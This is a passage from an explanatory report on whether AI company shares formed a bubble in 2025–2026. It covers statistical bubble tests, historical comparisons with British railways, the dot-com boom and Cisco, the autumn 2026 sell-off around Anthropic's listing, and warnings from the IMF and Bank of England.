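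Nobody can observe expected profits or buyers' motives directly, so statisticians usually test for accelerating prices. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, start from an equation for a share's daily price:

today's price = constant + δ × yesterday's price + effect of recent changes + random shock

If δ is 1, the price is a random walk, and a rise today doesn't make a larger rise tomorrow more likely. If δ is above 1, each gain tends to make the next one larger. With a constant of zero and no shocks, a δ of 1.002 would take a $100 share to about $165 in 250 trading days.

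The test estimates δ from an initial stretch of prices and multiplies δ − 1 by the number of days. It then adds one more day and repeats the calculation until the data run out. To see how high the result can go by chance, Sarkar and Wells simulated random walks and set a threshold that only about a tenth of them exceeded. The threshold is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of days, divided by ten. For 1,000 days that comes to 0.69, so the estimated δ has to be above 1.00069. They say a bubble starts when the result rises above the threshold and stays there for two months, and ends when the result drops below a separate threshold for a month.

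Sarkar and Wells let volatility change over time in their simulations, because older versions of the test tend to wrongly flag turbulent markets as bubbles. They applied both the older test and their own to daily prices of 12 technology and chip companies between 2018 and 2026. For the years from 2022, the older test flagged 11 of the 12, while theirs flagged six: Alphabet, Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir and the chipmaker TSMC. The episodes at Alphabet, Micron and TSMC began in September or October 2025 and were still going when the data ended. The test found no bubble in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026.

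These results are hard to use as investment advice. For Nvidia, the test dates a bubble from November 2023 to September 2024 (another part of the paper gives January to August 2024), yet the shares reached $147 in November 2024, up from $18 in January 2023. In the 1990s data, the test first signals a bubble in the Nasdaq in April 1995, with the index a little above 800. The index peaked at about 5,050 in March 2000 and fell to about 1,110 in October 2002, still above its level at the first signal. Someone who sold at that signal would have missed a sixfold rise.

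A deeper problem, which *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) also mentions, is that prices can accelerate because the business behind them is accelerating. With a constant of zero, a δ of 1.00069 means growth of about 19% a year, and many companies have increased their profits faster than that for several years. To measure how much this matters for a test that central banks use, Chen and colleagues simulated share prices during the spread of a major new technology, with no bubble. The test should have raised a false alarm in 5% of the simulations, but it did so in 93% when applied to prices and in all of them when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

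To correct for this, they estimate how much of the price technology can explain, using productivity, spending on information technology and patents, and test only the rest for a bubble. For the dot-com boom, the test finds signs of a bubble from December 1999 to March 2000. For the AI rally of 2020 to 2025, it finds none in the index, although Tesla and Apple still show signs of one.

This is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a boom can itself push up the technology measures. The method would then subtract part of the bubble along with the real gains. One of the three measures is investment in information technology, and Brightman and Gensler worry that such investment is excessive. Because the test counts this spending as a sign of real value, it can't show whether there has been too much of it.

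Nobody could have run these tests on Anthropic in March 2026, because they need a long series of market prices. Anthropic had only the valuations it negotiated with investors, including three in the year before Bloomberg's report. Sarkar and Wells left Palantir out of their 2018–2020 results for the same reason, since it listed only in September 2020. By 4 December 2026, Anthropic's shares had traded on 11 days. The shortest series in the simulations behind the threshold has 100 observations, and Anthropic will have that many daily prices around the middle of April 2027.

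### Railways, the internet and Cisco

Sarkar and Wells describe the British railway boom of the 1840s and the internet boom of the 1990s as periods when expectations exceeded what the businesses could earn. In both, sales were still growing when share prices peaked. Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000.

| | Sales growth around the peak | Later fall in share prices |
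|---|---|---|
| British railways | About 15% a year, 1843 to 1845 | About two-thirds by 1850 |
| Internet companies (US online advertising) | About 125% a year, 1997 to 1999 | 78% for the Nasdaq index by October 2002 |
| Cisco | 56% in the year to July 2000 | Almost 90% by October 2002 |

Railway shares roughly doubled in price between early 1843 and the summer of 1845. Investors often paid only about a tenth of a new share's price up front and owed the rest when the company asked for it. Companies kept asking after prices had started to fall, and many middle-class families had to pay for shares that were losing value.

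The railways' annual receipts roughly doubled between 1845 and 1850, from about £6.5 million to £13 million, but the network grew from about 2,400 miles to more than 6,000, so the average mile earned less. In 1847, the peak year for construction, companies spent about £44 million on building, roughly five times the railways' receipts. By comparison, the four largest builders of AI data centers planned to spend in 2026 about seven times the combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI, though the builders also have other customers.

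Companies never built about a third of the railway lines that Parliament approved. But they built about 6,200 miles of the lines approved from 1844 to 1846, and trains still run on many of those routes. Passengers and manufacturers got a national network much sooner than they would have if investors had been cautious, largely at the shareholders' expense.

In the internet boom, American online advertising revenue grew from $0.9 billion in 1997 to $8.1 billion in 2000, then fell to $6.0 billion by 2002. Many of the advertisers had been internet start-ups spending their investors' money. Telecom companies' revenue grew by less than 10% a year in the late 1990s, while they laid fiber for traffic they expected to grow many times faster. Lenders lost heavily along with shareholders, partly because equipment makers had financed their own customers. The phone company WorldCom went bankrupt in July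 2002, the largest American bankruptcy up to then, and most of its bondholders eventually recovered only a little over a third of what it owed them. Later internet companies could use the leftover fiber cheaply.

Cisco is the most useful comparison for Anthropic, because it was a profitable market leader with real customers. At its peak in March 2000, it was worth around $550 billion, about 29 times its revenue for that financial year. Its sales in the quarter to January 2001 were still 55% higher than a year earlier, although the share price had already fallen by about half. Sales fell 30% the next quarter, as telecom companies and start-ups stopped ordering. Cisco's yearly revenue eventually tripled, but its shares did not return to their March 2000 price until December 2025.

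On 4 December 2026 investors were paying about 26 times Anthropic's October run rate, close to Cisco's multiple at the peak. Anthropic is growing much faster than Cisco was, so investors get more growth for the same multiple. Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to rise by about 160% in 2027. Still, Cisco's record suggests that a company with fast-growing sales can be part of a bubble. It also points to the risk of relying on customers who depend on investors' money, as many of Anthropic's heaviest users do.

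An AI bust would probably leave less behind than the railway or telecom busts did. Most of Google's recent capital spending went to equipment with a life of about six years, whereas tracks and fiber lasted for decades. The buildings, power connections, models and methods for training them would remain.

### Software shares in early 2026

A month before Bloomberg's report, new Anthropic products drove down other companies' share prices. On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released plug-ins for Cowork, including one that reviewed contracts and did other legal work. On 3 February shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16%, and shares in the online legal service LegalZoom fell almost 20%. Bloomberg put the day's losses across software, data and financial companies at about $285 billion, more than 20 times Anthropic's run rate at the time.

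Some investors blamed the plug-ins, fearing that companies would use AI agents to do work for which they had been buying software. Others disagreed, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who called the idea illogical because agents would use existing software tools, not replace them. He had an interest in calming investors, but the plug-ins were minor news for such a large fall, since they were mostly written instructions for a model that customers could already use. Software shares had also been falling for months, partly because growth had slowed at some of the companies.

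If fear of AI agents did cause the fall, investors were selling because they thought AI would work too well, which is nearly the opposite of a bubble bursting. The fall also complicates the optimists' case, because money that customers move from software subscriptions to Claude raises Anthropic's revenue but adds nothing to the total that businesses spend on technology. An investor who owned the whole market could lose as much on software companies as they gained on AI.

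### The sell-off of November 2026

The autumn fall in share prices hit the companies that had gained most from AI spending. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a record on 6 October. By 20 November, Nvidia's shares had fallen 39% since then and Intel's 50%, according to *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic’s record IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Anthropic's first day of trading, 19 November, was one of the autumn's worst days for the rest of the stock market. The S&P 500 fell 2.0% and the Nasdaq index 2.3%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026). US indexes reached seven-month lows that day, which Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) and The Guardian, which she cites, both attributed to worries about AI.

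Interest rates were probably at least as important. Shares in about 92% of S&P 500 companies fell, and health care and consumer companies did worst. The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026) reported that market prices implied a 94% chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise rates in December. Higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits the most. If the return investors require rises from 8% to 9%, the present value of $100 of profit due in ten years falls from $46 to $42, or about 9%, while that of $100 due next year falls by less than 1%. AI shares can therefore fall sharply even if no one lowers their forecast of AI revenue.

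The boom may have helped cause the rate rises. Xinhua quoted Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, as warning that the economy could overheat from data center construction combined with consumers spending wealth they expected to have later. The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said the AI buildout was adding to inflation.

The next day's selling was heavier. The S&P 500 closed more than 10% below its record, the usual definition of a correction, and the Nasdaq was down for the year, according to the Associated Press's *AI stock sell-off sends S&P 500 into correction, Nasdaq negative for year* (2026). Lichtenberg quoted James Reilly of Capital Economics, who thought the falls "have further to run", but Goldman Sachs had just forecast that the S&P 500 would rise 17% to 8,700 by the end of 2027.

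Goldman's own research shows how much such a forecast depends on AI spending. Goldman estimated that the investment boom had lifted S&P 500 companies' earnings 25% above their trend. If that boost disappeared, earnings would fall by a fifth. Higgins described this risk in March when he suggested that the bubble might be in the earnings.

Prices then recovered quickly. The S&P 500 gained 5.6% in the week to 27 November, its best week since April 2025, according to Associated Press' *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026). Even so, with one trading day left in the month, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were on track for their worst November since 2008, Reuters reported in *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). AI shares rose again on 1 December, taking the S&P 500 to 7,404, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*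 (2026).

Shares fell again on 4 December. The Nasdaq lost 2.4% and the S&P 500 lost 1.5%, closing at 7,297, almost unchanged from a week earlier and still at least about 5% below its October record. This time the losses were concentrated in AI. Technology companies fell by more than 3.8% and Nvidia by 7.8%, while most other shares held up and bond yields went down. Xinhua said shares fell because OpenAI's run rate was nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter and Nvidia was expected to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report.

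Two months of falls and rebounds are poor evidence for or against a bubble under the price-based definition. The Nasdaq took two and a half years to reach its low after March 2000 and had several strong rallies in that time, but markets have also had many 10% corrections that didn't lead to larger falls.

### Warnings from central banks and the IMF

Officials have mostly avoided saying whether AI is a bubble. Their job is to keep the financial system working, so they care less about whether shares are overpriced than about who would be hurt if prices fell.

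In October, the International Monetary Fund named three growing risks to financial markets: an AI-driven market correction, rising government bond yields, and cyberattacks. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, examined 14 circular deals made since 2023. Investors in these deals provided about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in return for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. More than two-thirds of the funding was debt. The IMF recommended limits on borrowing in AI and higher capital requirements for banks that lend heavily to the sector.

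The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, also warned that AI could bring market shocks. Dina (2026), in *'Not everybody always wins'*, reported that companies had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt by the start of October. In November Bailey said that investors might be pricing in gains that come late or not at all, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). He also credited AI investment with helping the British economy do better than expected. The two views are compatible because a technology can raise output and still disappoint investors.

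The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. But it found that the autumn's market swings had so far spread little between markets and British banks had coped well.
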